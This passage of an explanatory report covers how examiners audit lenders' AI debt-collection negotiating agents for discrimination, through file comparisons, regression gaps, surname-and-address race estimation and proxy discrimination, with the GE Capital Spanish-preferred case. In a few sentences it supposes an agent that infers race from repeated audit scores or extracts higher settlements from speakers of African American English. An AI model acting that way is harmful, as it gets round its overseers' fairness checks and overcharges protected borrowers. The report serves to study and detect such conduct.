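| What examiners compare | Files from the protected group | Files from the control group |
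|---|---|---|
| Denials with approvals | 75 to 150 | 100 to 300 |
| Terms of approved loans | 50 to 75 | 60 to 100 |

A settlement is more like a loan term than an approval, so under the table's second row, examiners would read at most 175 of the 2,000 accounts in the running example. The table's ranges are for manual review, and the agencies have separate protocols for pricing reviews that use regression.

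For denials, examiners concentrate on *marginal* applicants, who were neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. The agencies have found discrimination more likely among these applicants, because staff have more room for judgment and can help some of them qualify. Marginal denials include applicants who narrowly missed a requirement and applicants who explained a gap in employment in a way another person might have believed. Marginal approvals include applicants for whom the lender relaxed a rule.

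For each reason for denial, examiners then rank the protected group's denied applicants by how close they came to qualifying. The closest is the *benchmark*. Any approved applicant from the control group who was no better qualified than the benchmark is an *overlap*, which the lender has to explain. Suppose a lender denied three group B applicants because their debt payments took up 43%, 46% and 50% of their income. An approved group A applicant at 45% overlaps with the applicant denied at 43%, and one at 47% overlaps with those denied at 43% and 46%.

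Examiners must also correct for unequal help from the lender. In the agencies' example, a lender counted a control group applicant's overtime pay, which lowered the applicant's debt ratio to 42%. It denied a protected group applicant at 46% without counting overtime that would have lowered the ratio to 41%. Examiners should use 41% for the comparison, since otherwise the unequal help would make the two applicants look different.

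Prices and other terms have no pass/fail cutoff, so examiners look for protected group borrowers who got poor terms and control group borrowers who got good terms despite being no better qualified under the lender's own standards. In the running example, they might find that a group B borrower who was 90 days late and earned $2,900 a month settled at 68%, while a group A borrower who was 95 days late and earned $3,000 a month settled at 56%. The group A borrower paid $480 less for no obvious reason, and the lender would have to explain the difference.

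When an agent is allowed to settle anywhere in a wide range, almost every borrower is marginal, meaning that their position is neither strong nor weak enough to make the result certain. Examiners therefore cannot save work by setting clear cases aside.

### The lender's chance to explain

Before reaching a conclusion, examiners show the lender's management the overlaps, other apparent differences, and any statistically significant gap in average prices. They write down every answer, including those the lender later abandons, and check them against the files.

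Examiners mainly check whether the lender applied its reasons consistently. If the lender says it gave someone a better deal because of a long customer relationship, examiners ask whether long-standing customers in the protected group benefited too. They may accept that two applicants with different strengths were a close call, but they should not accept this for identical applicants. They should be skeptical of a "gut feeling" unless the lender can name the fact behind it. A lender that blames random inconsistency has to show that similar borrowers in the protected group got the good outcome about as often as other borrowers. Lenders that use language models will naturally turn to this last defense, because the models can answer the same message differently on different occasions.

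The reason must also be the one the lender acted on. The agencies warn examiners not to assume this just because the file contains a legitimate one. An agent like DebtGPT writes out private reasoning before each message, but a language model can produce a sensible reason that had little to do with its offer. Examiners would still have to check whether the agent made the same offer to other borrowers in the same position.

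The agencies also considered cases where a lender says two borrowers got different terms because they were not similarly situated *as negotiators*. Examiners should then check whether the application records support this. If the records don't help, examiners can seek permission to ask the borrowers what terms the lender first quoted and how the negotiations went, to learn whether the lender treated both groups comparably. This approach seems to accept that harder bargaining can explain a better deal, as long as the lender would have responded the same way to anyone.

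When human staff negotiate, much of the history of the negotiation exists only in people's memories. A lender that keeps its AI agent's transcripts has the opening offer and every later concession in writing, so examiners should find that history easier to review.

### Measuring the gap

A few unequal pairs may be due to chance. To find out whether there is a pattern, examiners and lenders measure the difference between whole groups.

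For yes-or-no outcomes, examiners commonly use the adverse impact ratio. Suppose the agent offers a hardship plan, with smaller payments for a few months, to 45% of group B and 60% of group A. The ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. That is below both the 0.90 that some commentators look for in loan approvals and the 0.80 that federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring.

The ratio is least informative when almost everyone gets the good outcome. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, even though the lender turns down applicants in the second group twice as often.

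For amounts, the usual measure is the *standardized mean difference*:

(average for group B − average for group A) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual borrowers are spread around the average. Dividing a gap by it puts dollars, percentages and credit scores on one scale, so a lender can compare gaps across products. But the result doesn't show what the gap costs in dollars, so an auditor should report that too.

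Neither measure adjusts for differences between borrowers. In the running example, lenders might well settle for less on older debts, which are harder to collect. Splitting the accounts by how late they are gives this result.

| Time late | Group A borrowers | Group A average | Group B borrowers | Group B average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 180 days | 500 | 60% | 700 | 64% | 4 points |
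| 180 days or more | 500 | 50% | 300 | 54% | 4 points |
| All accounts | 1,000 | 55% | 1,000 | 61% | 6 points |

In both rows, group B pays 4 points more than group A, or $160 a borrower. This is the *conditional gap*, the difference between equally late borrowers in the two groups. The other 2 points of the overall gap, or $80, arise because 70% of group B's accounts are in the more expensive band, compared with 50% of group A's. If payments by borrowers of the same group and lateness have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standardized difference is 4 / 10 = 0.4.

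Whether to ignore the other 2 points depends on the claim. If the lender applied its lateness rule to everyone alike, those points are not evidence of disparate treatment. But a plaintiff with a disparate impact claim under state law could challenge the lateness rule, in which case the 2 points would be part of the harm.

A regression does the same job when there are too many factors for a table. Here it would be:

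settlement percentage = a + b × (1 if in group B) + c × (1 if 180 days late or more) + error

Fitting this to the example gives a = 60, b = 4 and c = −10. Here a is the average for group A's more recent debts, b is the conditional gap, and c means that older debts settle for 10 points less. For yes-or-no outcomes, examiners usually use *logistic regression*, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of approval.

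An estimate also has a margin of error. With 2,000 accounts and a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of b is about 0.46, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3.1 to 4.9 points ($124 to $196). A gap that large is *statistically significant*, meaning it would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the agent treated the groups alike. Statistical significance depends heavily on the number of accounts. A gap of a tenth of a point, or $4, would pass the usual test with 200,000 accounts, while a gap of 4 points would fail it with only 40 borrowers in each group. *Practical significance* is whether the gap is big enough to matter, which is a judgment about money and fairness.

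### What to leave in and what to leave out

The accuracy of the conditional gap depends on the choice of factors. If an auditor leaves out a factor that legitimately affects the terms and differs between the groups, the regression includes its effect in the group gap. Suppose that borrowers with steady jobs settle 10 points higher than others, and that in each lateness band 60% of group B and 40% of group A have steady jobs. Jobs then account for 2 points of the 4-point gap, so an auditor who ignores them reports a gap twice as large as the one between comparable borrowers.

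The opposite mistake is to control for something that the unequal treatment produced. Suppose instead that the groups are equally poor, but the agent marks 60% of group A and 20% of group B as in hardship, and takes 10 points off for anyone it marks. That alone produces a gap of 4 points. If the auditor compares only borrowers with the same mark, the gap disappears and the agent looks fair, because the auditor has treated the agent's biased marks as facts about the borrowers.

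Adding more factors does not always make a comparison fairer. Lateness is a fairly safe control because the lender knew it before the conversation began. It is much harder to decide whether to control for things that emerged during the conversation, such as how often a borrower asked for a discount.

### One examination from start to finish

Calem and Longhofer (2000), in *Anatomy of a Fair-Lending Exam*, follow a Federal Reserve examination of a large mortgage lender, which they call typical. The examiners began with the mortgage data that lenders must publish. They matched each minority applicant to white applicants with similar incomes and loan amounts, in the same market and at about the same time. The lender had denied 16.9% of the minority applicants and 11.3% of their matches. For ordinary home purchase loans in one metropolitan area, the denial rates were 17.3% and 8.4%, and the examiners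 chose to investigate those loans.

This first screen could not account for credit history, so the examiners collected 72 facts from each file. They selected 420 files and kept 340 after removing those with errors and those from a special loan program with its own rules. The lender had denied 30 of the 154 minority applicants and 13 of the 186 white applicants in this sample.

Economists then looked for the logistic regression that best described how the lender made decisions. They found, for example, that the share of income going to debt payments mattered at 40% and again at 45%, and that past bankruptcies and similar events mattered more than minor late payments. After they controlled for such factors, minority applicants were still less likely to be approved, and the difference was statistically significant at the 2% level.

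The size of the effect depended on the applicant. A strong white applicant had a 97.4% chance of approval, and an otherwise identical minority applicant had a 92.7% chance. For applicants borrowing more than 80% of the home's value, the chances were 92.8% and 81.5%. In the first comparison, the adverse impact ratio was 0.95, which is close to parity, but the minority applicant was 2.8 times as likely to be denied.

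The examiners next read the file of every denied applicant. The lender had denied 20 of the 43 mainly because the application was incomplete or because it could not verify information such as income. Most of these applications came through mortgage brokers. Other applicants had unpaid debts in collection, which the examiners had not recorded separately from paid ones. A few had unusual problems, such as an apartment in a building with many vacancies. The examiners found no sign that the lender had spent less time on minority applicants' incomplete files or had treated similar applicants with unpaid collections differently. They concluded there was no evidence of illegal discrimination.

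Calem and Longhofer conclude from this that statistics and file review should be used together, since the regression raised a suspicion that examiners then resolved by reading the files. The case supports them on omitted variables but is less reassuring about incomplete files. When the economists compared only denials for incomplete files with approvals, the gap between groups was again significant, and Calem and Longhofer note that such a gap can appear if staff try harder to get missing documents from white applicants. The examiners had to rely on judgment to decide whether this had happened. Only six of the denied files list open collections, five of them from minority applicants, so there was also little evidence for checking that explanation.

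### What lenders test for themselves

Much fair lending work happens inside lenders, where outsiders rarely see it. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about this work. Every interviewee at a firm subject to fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending team.

The teams typically start by ranking models by risk, with models that directly affect customers ranked higher. They then review each input, and some keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. They also test the riskiest models, such as those that approve loans or set prices, for disparate impact. Participants named adverse impact ratios, standardized mean differences and *marginal effects*, which measure how much belonging to a group changes the predicted outcome with other factors held constant. The 4 points in the running example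 are a marginal effect. The teams look for gaps that are both statistically and practically significant.

Beyond this, practice varies widely, and participants blamed the lack of concrete guidance from regulators. One institution compares its model's predictions with past default rates for each racial group and considers the risk low if the model does not widen the differences. A lawyer at another said it often sees little value in testing ordinary models that use standard credit data. One engineer said firms mostly test for race and sex because regulators seemed content with that. Firms may therefore do little testing for age, receipt of public assistance or the exercise of consumer credit rights.

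Participants said examinations pushed them to do this work more than fear of lawsuits did, so the recent changes at the agencies matter even for lenders that could still be sued for disparate impact. Black and colleagues also cite a CFPB memo from before the new rule, which said the agency would not pursue bias assessments "based solely on statistical evidence". Under that policy, a regression gap may still help CFPB examiners choose which files to review, but it would not be enough by itself.

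The interviews do not cover smaller lenders or state regulators, and Black and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given incomplete accounts because the subject is legally sensitive. The interviews also took place before the CFPB finished its rule, so they are better evidence of what lenders had built than of what lenders will keep.

These programs suit models with a list of inputs. When a model shows a gap, most firms use *drop-one analysis*, in which they remove one input at a time, retrain the model and see whether the gap shrinks. Some participants already consider this outdated for complex models. The method has no obvious equivalent for an agent whose main input is what the borrower says.

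### Where bargaining strains the comparison

Examiners need fixed criteria to compare files. Two borrowers are similar if the lender's own standards would rank them alike, and the Federal Reserve's economists could work out those standards because the mortgage lender had written policies and mostly followed them. A lender that uses a negotiating agent may have set only a permitted range of terms, a goal and a phrase such as "extreme hardship". How much a lost job or a polite request counts then depends on what the model learned in training, which may not be written down anywhere. Examiners can treat the lack of a standard as a warning sign, but that does not help them decide which borrowers should have received the same terms.

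Examiners also need a complete file. Calem and Longhofer note that even in mortgage lending, a lender that sees a bad enough credit report may never check the applicant's income, so the contents of the file depend on earlier steps in the decision. This happens routinely in a negotiation, because the agent's questions largely determine what the borrower reveals. If the agent asks one borrower about medical bills and does not ask another, only the first has a documented hardship. A transcript records everything the two sides said, but it does not show what the second borrower would have answered.

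Finally, the usual measures treat a decision as something a lender makes once, like a mortgage approval. A settlement comes at the end of a series of offers, and the final percentage reflects both what the agent offered and when the borrower stopped negotiating. In the running example, the agent might have opened at 70% with everyone and then conceded faster to group A, or it might have opened higher with group B and conceded at the same pace. Both patterns could produce the same averages, but an examiner would have to question different conduct in each.

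Borrowers who give up have no final terms to compare, so they would drop out of the comparison without a rule for including them. Under the 2009 interagency procedures, if a protected group applicant for a mortgage withdrew after receiving an offer with a price, examiners were to count the application as an approval and compare the offered terms. An auditor could likewise use the last offer each borrower heard before hanging up.

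## Estimating race when lenders do not record it

In the running example, every borrower had a group label, A or B. A real lender with 2,000 late credit card accounts would usually have no record of its borrowers' race. Auditors therefore have to estimate race to compare groups, and errors in the estimates affect the measured gap.

### Why most lenders have no record

Regulation B generally forbids creditors to ask about race, color, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction, on the theory that lenders will find it harder to discriminate on traits they don't know. Home mortgages are the main exception. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race, which is how Calem and Longhofer's examiners knew it. Car loan data generally don't include borrowers' demographics, according to the Chicago Fed. The same is true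 of data on credit cards and most other debts that reach collectors.

Collection is part of a credit transaction, so an agent that asked a late borrower about ethnicity would break the ban on asking. The CFPB's 2026 rule does not seem to have changed this. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists changes to three areas: disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. Financial Services Perspectives lists the same three, and neither source mentions the ban.

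Regulation B does let a lender ask these questions in a "self-test" of its own compliance, if it tells borrowers why it is asking and that they need not answer. But Black and colleagues found that firms were nervous about collecting demographic data. They suggest the law may be part of the reason, because it requires firms that hold such data to test for discrimination. One lawyer they interviewed said that voluntary testing could add to a firm's legal risk.

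### From a name and an address to a probability

The usual substitute for recorded race is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which estimates race or ethnicity from surname and address. Marc Elliott and colleagues proposed it in 2009 and tested it on health plan records. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains how the agency adapted it for lending. According to Black and colleagues, that paper gave many firms a tacit way to test without asking borrowers their race or ethnicity.

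For each of six racial and ethnic groups r, a surname s and an area g, the formula is:

P(r | s, g) = p(r | s) × q(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all six groups)

Here p(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and q(g | r) is the share of group r's US adults who live in area g. The CFPB gives the example of the surname Smith in California, using surnames from the 2000 census and adult populations from the 2010 census.

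| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group's US adults living in California | Product | Probability for a Smith in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

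Only 6% of Black adults live in California, compared with 12% of all adults, so a person named Smith who lives there is less likely to be Black than Smiths nationwide.

A state gives only a rough location, so the CFPB uses the census block group, an area of a few streets, where it can. Suppose this Smith lives in a block group of 1,000 adults, of whom 600 are Black, 300 white and 100 Hispanic. Combining these invented local figures with the real surname shares and national counts raises the probability that this Smith is Black from 17% to 77%.

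Address predicts whether a borrower is Black better than surname does. In the CFPB's test on mortgage applicants, the correlation between estimated and reported race for Black applicants was 0.40 using surname alone, 0.58 using address alone and 0.70 using both. For Hispanic applicants, the correlation was 0.78 using surname alone, and adding the address improved it little. The surname Garcia is easy to classify because 91% of people with that name identified as Hispanic in 2020, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). Williams is harder because 48% of people with that name were Black and 46% were white in 2010, according to NameCensus, a private site that republishes census data.

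BISG assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live. If Black people named Jones clustered in one neighborhood, the estimates there would be inaccurate. The CFPB also drops anyone whose surname is not on the census list, which covers about 90% of the population, so the auditor in the running example could lose about 200 of the 2,000 borrowers. The tables the Census Bureau released in April 2026 include race by first name as well as by surname, which may help with names like Williams.

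### What error does to a gap

An auditor can use these probabilities to assign borrowers to groups with a cutoff, for instance by treating everyone above 50% as a member of group B. The auditor can also use them as weights, so that a borrower with an 80% chance of belonging to B counts as 0.8 of a person in B and 0.2 of a person in A. Or the auditor can put the probability itself into the regression, in place of the column that marks each borrower as B or not B.

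Suppose that group A settles at 60% of the balance and group B at 64%, with everyone equally late. The true gap is 4 points. BISG places 1,000 borrowers in mostly-B neighborhoods, each with an 80% chance of belonging to B, and 1,000 in mostly-A neighborhoods, each with a 10% chance. These probabilities are correct on average. With a 50% cutoff, 80% of the B labels and 90% of the A labels are right. The average for borrowers labelled B is 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 60 = 63.2%, and for those labelled A it is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 64 = 60.4%. The measured gap is:

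4 × (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 2.8 points

That is $112 a borrower instead of $160. Mistaken labels mix the two groups together and make them look more alike than they are.

This formula works only if the errors are unrelated to the outcome, meaning that a group A borrower in a mostly-B neighborhood gets the same terms as any other group A borrower. If the agent's terms instead depend only on the neighborhood, perhaps because incomes differ, everyone in the mostly-B neighborhoods settles at 63.2% and everyone else at 60.4%. The auditor sees the same two averages as before, but the true gap is only 2.0 points, because 200 group A borrowers pay the higher rate and 100 group B borrowers pay the lower one. The cutoff overstates the gap by about 40%.

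| Method | Measured gap | True gap if terms follow the group | True gap if terms follow the neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 50% | 2.8 points | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Probabilities as weights | 2.0 points | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Probability in a regression | 4.0 points | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression divides the 2.8-point difference in terms by the 0.7 difference in probability to get 4.0, which is right in the first case and twice the true figure in the second. Weighting gives the right figure in the second case and half the true figure in the first. If group and neighborhood both raise group B's payments, the true figure lies between the two estimates. In this example everyone in a neighborhood has the same estimated probability, so the auditor cannot tell from the data which case applies and should report both figures. If surnames varied within each neighborhood, the auditor could compare neighbors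 with different probabilities. As long as surnames do not themselves affect the terms, a gap between these neighbors would suggest that group affects the terms, and no gap would suggest that neighborhood does.

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) describes how the consultant Richard Pace tested the regression on simulated fees. When Pace added a fee directly by race, which is disparate treatment, the regression measured the gap correctly. When the fee depended on the neighborhood's median income, which is closer to disparate impact, the result was materially wrong. The regression is therefore less reliable for disparate impact claims, which the CFPB has stopped accepting but some states still allow.

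The regression is also less precise than it would be if the auditor knew everyone's group. In the example above, its margin of error is more than 40% wider.

### How accurate the estimates are

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 people who had applied for mortgages in 2011 and 2012 and had reported their race. In a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one non-Black applicant, BISG gives the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. The equivalent figure for American Indian and multiracial applicants is only 68%, where chance would give 50%, so an audit based on BISG can provide little evidence about these groups.

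Assigning race with a probability cutoff did much worse than those figures suggest. An 80% cutoff identified 65% of the Hispanic applicants but, by the counts in the CFPB's tables, only 39% of the Black applicants. The CFPB therefore uses the probabilities directly. But adding them up gave 14,262 Black applicants when there were 11,871, which is 20% too many. The CFPB suggests this happened because the method uses figures for the whole population, while mortgage applicants are more likely to be white. People in debt collection also differ from the general population, and the method could undercount Black people among them.

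The CFPB used BISG against car lenders, including in its 2013 case against Ally, and the industry attacked the method. A 2014 study by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, funded by a trade group, the American Financial Services Association, reported that an 80% cutoff correctly identified only about a quarter of Black mortgage applicants. It also argued that BISG exaggerated the gaps in car loan prices. The criticism of cutoffs is sound, and the CFPB's own tables support it, but the CFPB did not use a cutoff, so that figure does not describe its method. The overcount is a better objection because it can inflate the number of borrowers a lender has to compensate.

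Later evidence suggests that errors in estimating race often hide gaps. Fisher and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Daniel Greenwald and others of small business loan applications on the online marketplace Lendio. The study found an approval gap of 1.4 points when it used BISG probabilities as weights and 2.3 points when it estimated race from images. The image estimates can also be wrong, so the true gap is unknown. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) has the same problem. It compares BISG with commercial demographic data on about 300 million records, and those data are also inferred.

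Newer methods mostly still use names and addresses but improve the calculation. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) describes BIRDiE, which in effect compares people with different surnames who live in the same kind of place, so that neighborhood effects largely cancel out. On North Carolina voter records, which include race, BIRDiE cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

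Fisher and colleagues tested the regression approach on 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023. The public data include race and location but no names, so they drew a random surname for each applicant from those common in the applicant's racial group. The true adverse impact ratio between Black and white applicants was 0.87. The weighting method was typically off by 10.6 points and made the lender look fairer than it was, so a lender that fails the 0.90 rule of thumb would have appeared to pass. The regression was off by 2.2 points when they also adjusted the population figures for the applicants' incomes. The test favors their method somewhat, because the random surnames satisfy its main assumption by design.

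Methods that estimate race from surnames assume that a surname affects the outcome only through race. This is reasonable for a credit score calculated without the name. But Yang and colleagues included the debtor's name in their debt collection agent's instructions, and a language model might respond differently to a name like Washington than to a name like Smith, even when both borrowers are Black. An auditor using these methods should first check whether the agent is given the name.

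### Guessing from the conversation

An auditor of a negotiating agent also has recordings, and borrowers' accents, languages and remarks may suggest their race or national origin. No federal rule appears to expressly allow or forbid auditors to infer these traits from recordings. Regulation B's ban applies to asking about them. Examiners reviewing files may use a surname as a proxy for ethnicity, or a first name as a proxy for sex. Mortgage rules require lenders to record race from "visual observation or surname" when someone applying in person declines to state it. They do not require lenders to guess it from the voice of someone applying by phone.

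The strongest objection to inferring race from speech is that the labeling errors are correlated with the outcome, because the agent reacts to the same speech. Suppose the agent concedes less to people with a certain accent, who settle at 64% of their debt while everyone else settles at 60%. If 60% of borrowers in group B and 10% in group A have the accent, group B averages 62.4% and group A 60.4%, a true gap of 2 points. An auditor who labels everyone with the accent as B and everyone else as A will report a gap of 4 points. That figure correctly measures how differently the agent treats people with the accent, but it overstates the gap between the groups.

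Names and addresses on file before the call are a better starting point for an audit because they avoid part of this problem. Some facts in a recording are still safe to use because they need no guessing. The lender knows whether a call was in Spanish, and language is closely tied to national origin. An auditor can also search for calls in which a borrower mentions Social Security or invokes the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, either of which puts a prohibited basis on the record.

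The auditor's guesses about race would also be new sensitive data about people who never agreed to be classified, and many of the guesses would be wrong. Privacy law protects these people unevenly. For example, Illinois's biometric privacy statute restricts the collection of voiceprints, but it exempts financial institutions covered by federal financial privacy law, and software that only classifies accents may not create a voiceprint.

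If the agent had access to the estimates of race, the lender could face a claim of disparate treatment. Many of the lenders that Black and colleagues studied keep demographic data from the staff who build models. One lets its modelers check for bias with an automated tool but limits how often they can run it, because with enough runs they could infer the demographic data. An agent trained on repeated audit scores could learn the same information.

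The audit's results could also be used against the lender in court. Regulation B can keep the results of a self-test confidential, but only if the test produces information that the lender could not have derived from its existing records. Estimating race from a stored call or an address probably does not qualify, but a voluntary survey might. Even a small survey would let the auditor check the BISG estimates against the race borrowers report, although people who have just settled a debt may be reluctant to reply.

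## Proxy discrimination, from account flags to speech

Auditors call BISG a proxy method because it lets them estimate a trait they cannot observe. Fair lending lawyers also use "proxy" for a kind of discrimination, in which a lender that never looks at race uses a neutral-looking fact about borrowers in its place. Banks did this when they refused loans to whole neighborhoods because of who lived there. This second sense has mattered more since the CFPB's 2026 rule, which still allows ECOA claims about neutral criteria only if they are proxy claims.

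### What makes a feature a proxy

Correlation with race is too broad a test for whether a feature is a proxy for race, though many writers use it. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, warns that an auditor who looked only for correlations could flag a great many features. Even a correlated feature that a lender uses is not necessarily a proxy, since income is correlated with race and lenders have good reason to consider it.

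The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define *proxy discrimination* more narrowly, as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the lender at least partly because of its link to the group's protected trait. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) gives the example of a car insurer that finds that customers of a men's clothing store make more claims. Shopping there predicts claims because the shoppers are mostly men, not because it makes anyone a worse driver.

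To see the difference in the running example, suppose the lender wants to predict the most each borrower would pay, which averages 55% of the balance in group A and 61% in group B. The lender has two facts on file about each borrower, whether they have a steady job and whether they have a certain store's loyalty card. Each is true of 200 of the 1,000 borrowers in group A and 800 of the 1,000 in group B.

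| Feature | Group A without it | Group A with it | Group B without it | Group B with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 53% | 63% | 53% | 63% |
| Loyalty card | 55% | 55% | 61% | 61% |

The two features are equally correlated with group, and both predict payment if the lender does not know the group. Borrowers with steady jobs would pay 10 points more than others, and borrowers with loyalty cards would pay 3.6 points more (59.8% against 56.2%). Within each group, borrowers with steady jobs would still pay 10 points more, but the card makes no difference. The card is useful only for guessing who belongs to group B, so a lender that based its offers on it would be using a proxy. A lender that based its offers on the job would also charge group B more, but this would be ordinary disparate impact.

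Tschantz describes a way to run this test on a real model. The auditor trains one version with access to group membership and one without, then compares how heavily each relies on the feature. Here, the card's weight would fall from 3.6 points to zero once group membership was an input, while the job's weight would stay at 10. Most real features would fall between the two, so being a proxy is a matter of degree.

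The protected trait does not have to affect the outcome directly. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an insurer that cannot measure how carefully people drive. If women drive more carefully and more often work part-time, the insurer's model may use part-time work as a stand-in for sex when predicting claims. The paper also describes a hiring model that judges applicants by their vocabulary, which reflects their education. If education also tends to weaken religious belief, the model will disadvantage religious applicants. Prince and Schwarcz's definition does not count this as proxy discrimination, because vocabulary would predict qualifications just as well among people of the same religion.

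### Postcode, language, college and dialect

A postcode can predict payment because it reflects local wages, in which case it stands in for income, which the lender could ask about directly. If it still predicts payment once the lender knows a borrower's income and job, but not among borrowers of the same race, it is a proxy for race. An auditor who has only BISG estimates of race can't test this cleanly, because those estimates are based partly on the borrower's address.

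Language preference is closely linked to national origin. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2014) against GE Capital Retail Bank cites census figures showing that 34% of Hispanic people aged five and over spoke Spanish at home and spoke English less than "very well", compared with 0.22% of non-Hispanic white people. A lender might cite the higher cost of Spanish-speaking staff as a reason unrelated to national origin, but that reason is much weaker if its software can already bargain in Spanish.

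The college a borrower attended can reveal a prohibited basis for lending decisions. Attending a women's college reveals sex almost perfectly, and attending a historically Black college strongly suggests race. A borrower's college can also predict earnings for reasons unrelated to race or sex. In the Massachusetts case against Earnest, the attorney general objected to a variable based on the applicant's college, its average loan default rate.

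Dialect is the hardest of the four. African American English has no obvious connection to how much a person can pay, but an agent rewarded for collecting more might learn that people who speak it accept higher settlements. If Black borrowers who speak the dialect settle at the same percentages as Black borrowers who do not, the dialect is a proxy for race. If they settle higher, perhaps because they have had less contact with banks, then under Prince and Schwarcz's test some of the dialect's predictive power does not come from race. Seeking higher settlements from them would still be unfair, so the definition can miss conduct that many people would call discriminatory.

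### The GE Capital case

Two government agencies have brought a case over debt settlement offers that depended on a feature closely tied to national origin. Between 2009 and 2012, GE Capital Retail Bank, a credit card issuer renamed Synchrony Bank in June 2014, mailed two offers to customers who had fallen behind on payments.

| | Statement credit | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Period in question | March 2010 to March 2012 | January 2009 to March 2012 |
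| Who qualified | Balance over $700, three payments due, more than $150 due, credit score below 670 | Balance over $200, four or more payments due, nothing paid in 90 days, risk score within the bank's limits |
| What the bank offered | A credit of $25 to $100 for making three payments | To close the debt for 25% to 55% of the balance |

According to the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2014), about 400,000 borrowers received the letters. About 108,000 others, roughly one in five of those who qualified, did not, because their accounts carried a "Spanish-preferred" note or they had a mailing address in Puerto Rico. A customer who owed $2,000 could have settled the debt for between $500 and $1,100, while an excluded customer with the same balance still owed the full amount.

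The bank did not send these letters to Spanish-preferred customers in English or Spanish. The lack of a Spanish version does not explain this, because the bank generally wrote to these customers in English when it had nothing in Spanish. The complaint includes no reason for the exclusion.

The bank found the exclusions itself and reported them to the CFPB in 2012. The CFPB reviewed them in 2013 and referred the matter to the Justice Department in March 2014. Both agencies settled with the bank that June for $169 million in relief, which the Justice Department called the largest federal settlement ever over credit card discrimination. The bank had already provided $131.8 million of that relief to about 84,000 borrowers. It neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings, and no court ruled on the facts.

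The relief averaged about $1,560 a person, but the bank paid only $8 million of it to customers. The CFPB reports that $158 million was credits and waivers on debts the bank had already written off as uncollectible. The settlement therefore probably cost the bank much less than $169 million, although a cancelled debt is still valuable to the person who owed it.

The CFPB ended the order on 12 May 2025. Its *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) gives two reasons. The bank had fulfilled its obligations, and because the order relied "in part" on disparate impact, ending it was in line with President Trump's executive order on the subject. The Justice Department had also alleged that the exclusion was intentional, willful or reckless, so the termination leaves open whether the same conduct would be lawful today.

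It is also unclear whether the bank's conduct fits Prince and Schwarcz's definition. The exclusion harmed Hispanic customers, but the public record does not show whether the bank found the flag and the address useful because they indicated national origin or for an administrative reason, such as a shortage of staff who could take calls in Spanish. The Justice Department did not have to resolve this, since it alleged both unjustified impact and intent. The question would matter much more under the CFPB's 2026 rule.

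The flag made the exclusion easy to find. "Spanish-preferred" was a field in the bank's records, the bank applied the exclusion as a fixed rule, and most of the criteria for the offers were simple numbers. Anyone with access to the database could list the customers who qualified and count those who had received no letter, without estimating anyone's race or national origin or working out who was similarly situated. The agencies could also calculate the financial harm, because the bank had already set the terms of the offers it withheld.

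If a bargaining agent conceded less to people with Spanish accents, every borrower would get an offer and no field would record the accent. An auditor might notice that Hispanic borrowers paid more on average, but would have to rule out many other explanations before attributing the difference to their accents.

### Why reviewing variables fails for speech

The fair lending teams that Black and colleagues interviewed usually look for proxies by checking a model's inputs one at a time. To apply the definition fully, a reviewer must determine whether an input can predict a prohibited basis, whether the model relies on it, and whether it would still be useful among borrowers of the same group. The first step is fairly easy when the lender has demographic data or estimates, because the reviewer can train a small model to guess race from the input and see how often it is right.

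Even with an ordinary credit model, this review can miss proxies, because several harmless-looking inputs can together reveal a trait that none reveals alone. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) addresses this by searching a model's intermediate calculations as well as its inputs, and describes algorithms for removing the proxies from the model. Reviewers also disagree about where to stop. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out that the term "racial proxy" has no obvious definition for programmers trying to remove every one. Removing everything correlated with race would remove income too.

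A bargaining agent's main input is a conversation, so the reviewer has no list of variables to check. Treating each word as a variable would not help much, because one phrase can carry several kinds of information. A borrower who says "I be working weekends" tells the agent about a regular source of income in a grammatical form typical of African American English, so the lender cannot simply delete the dialect and keep the fact about income.

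The reviewer's first step also stops being informative, because speech nearly always gives some clue to a speaker's background. Weerts and colleagues similarly point out that a modern model can predict skin color from photographs of faces, but that this does not mean every system using the photographs relies on skin color. The auditor has to find out whether the agent uses the clues in speech, usually by changing them and seeing whether the terms change.

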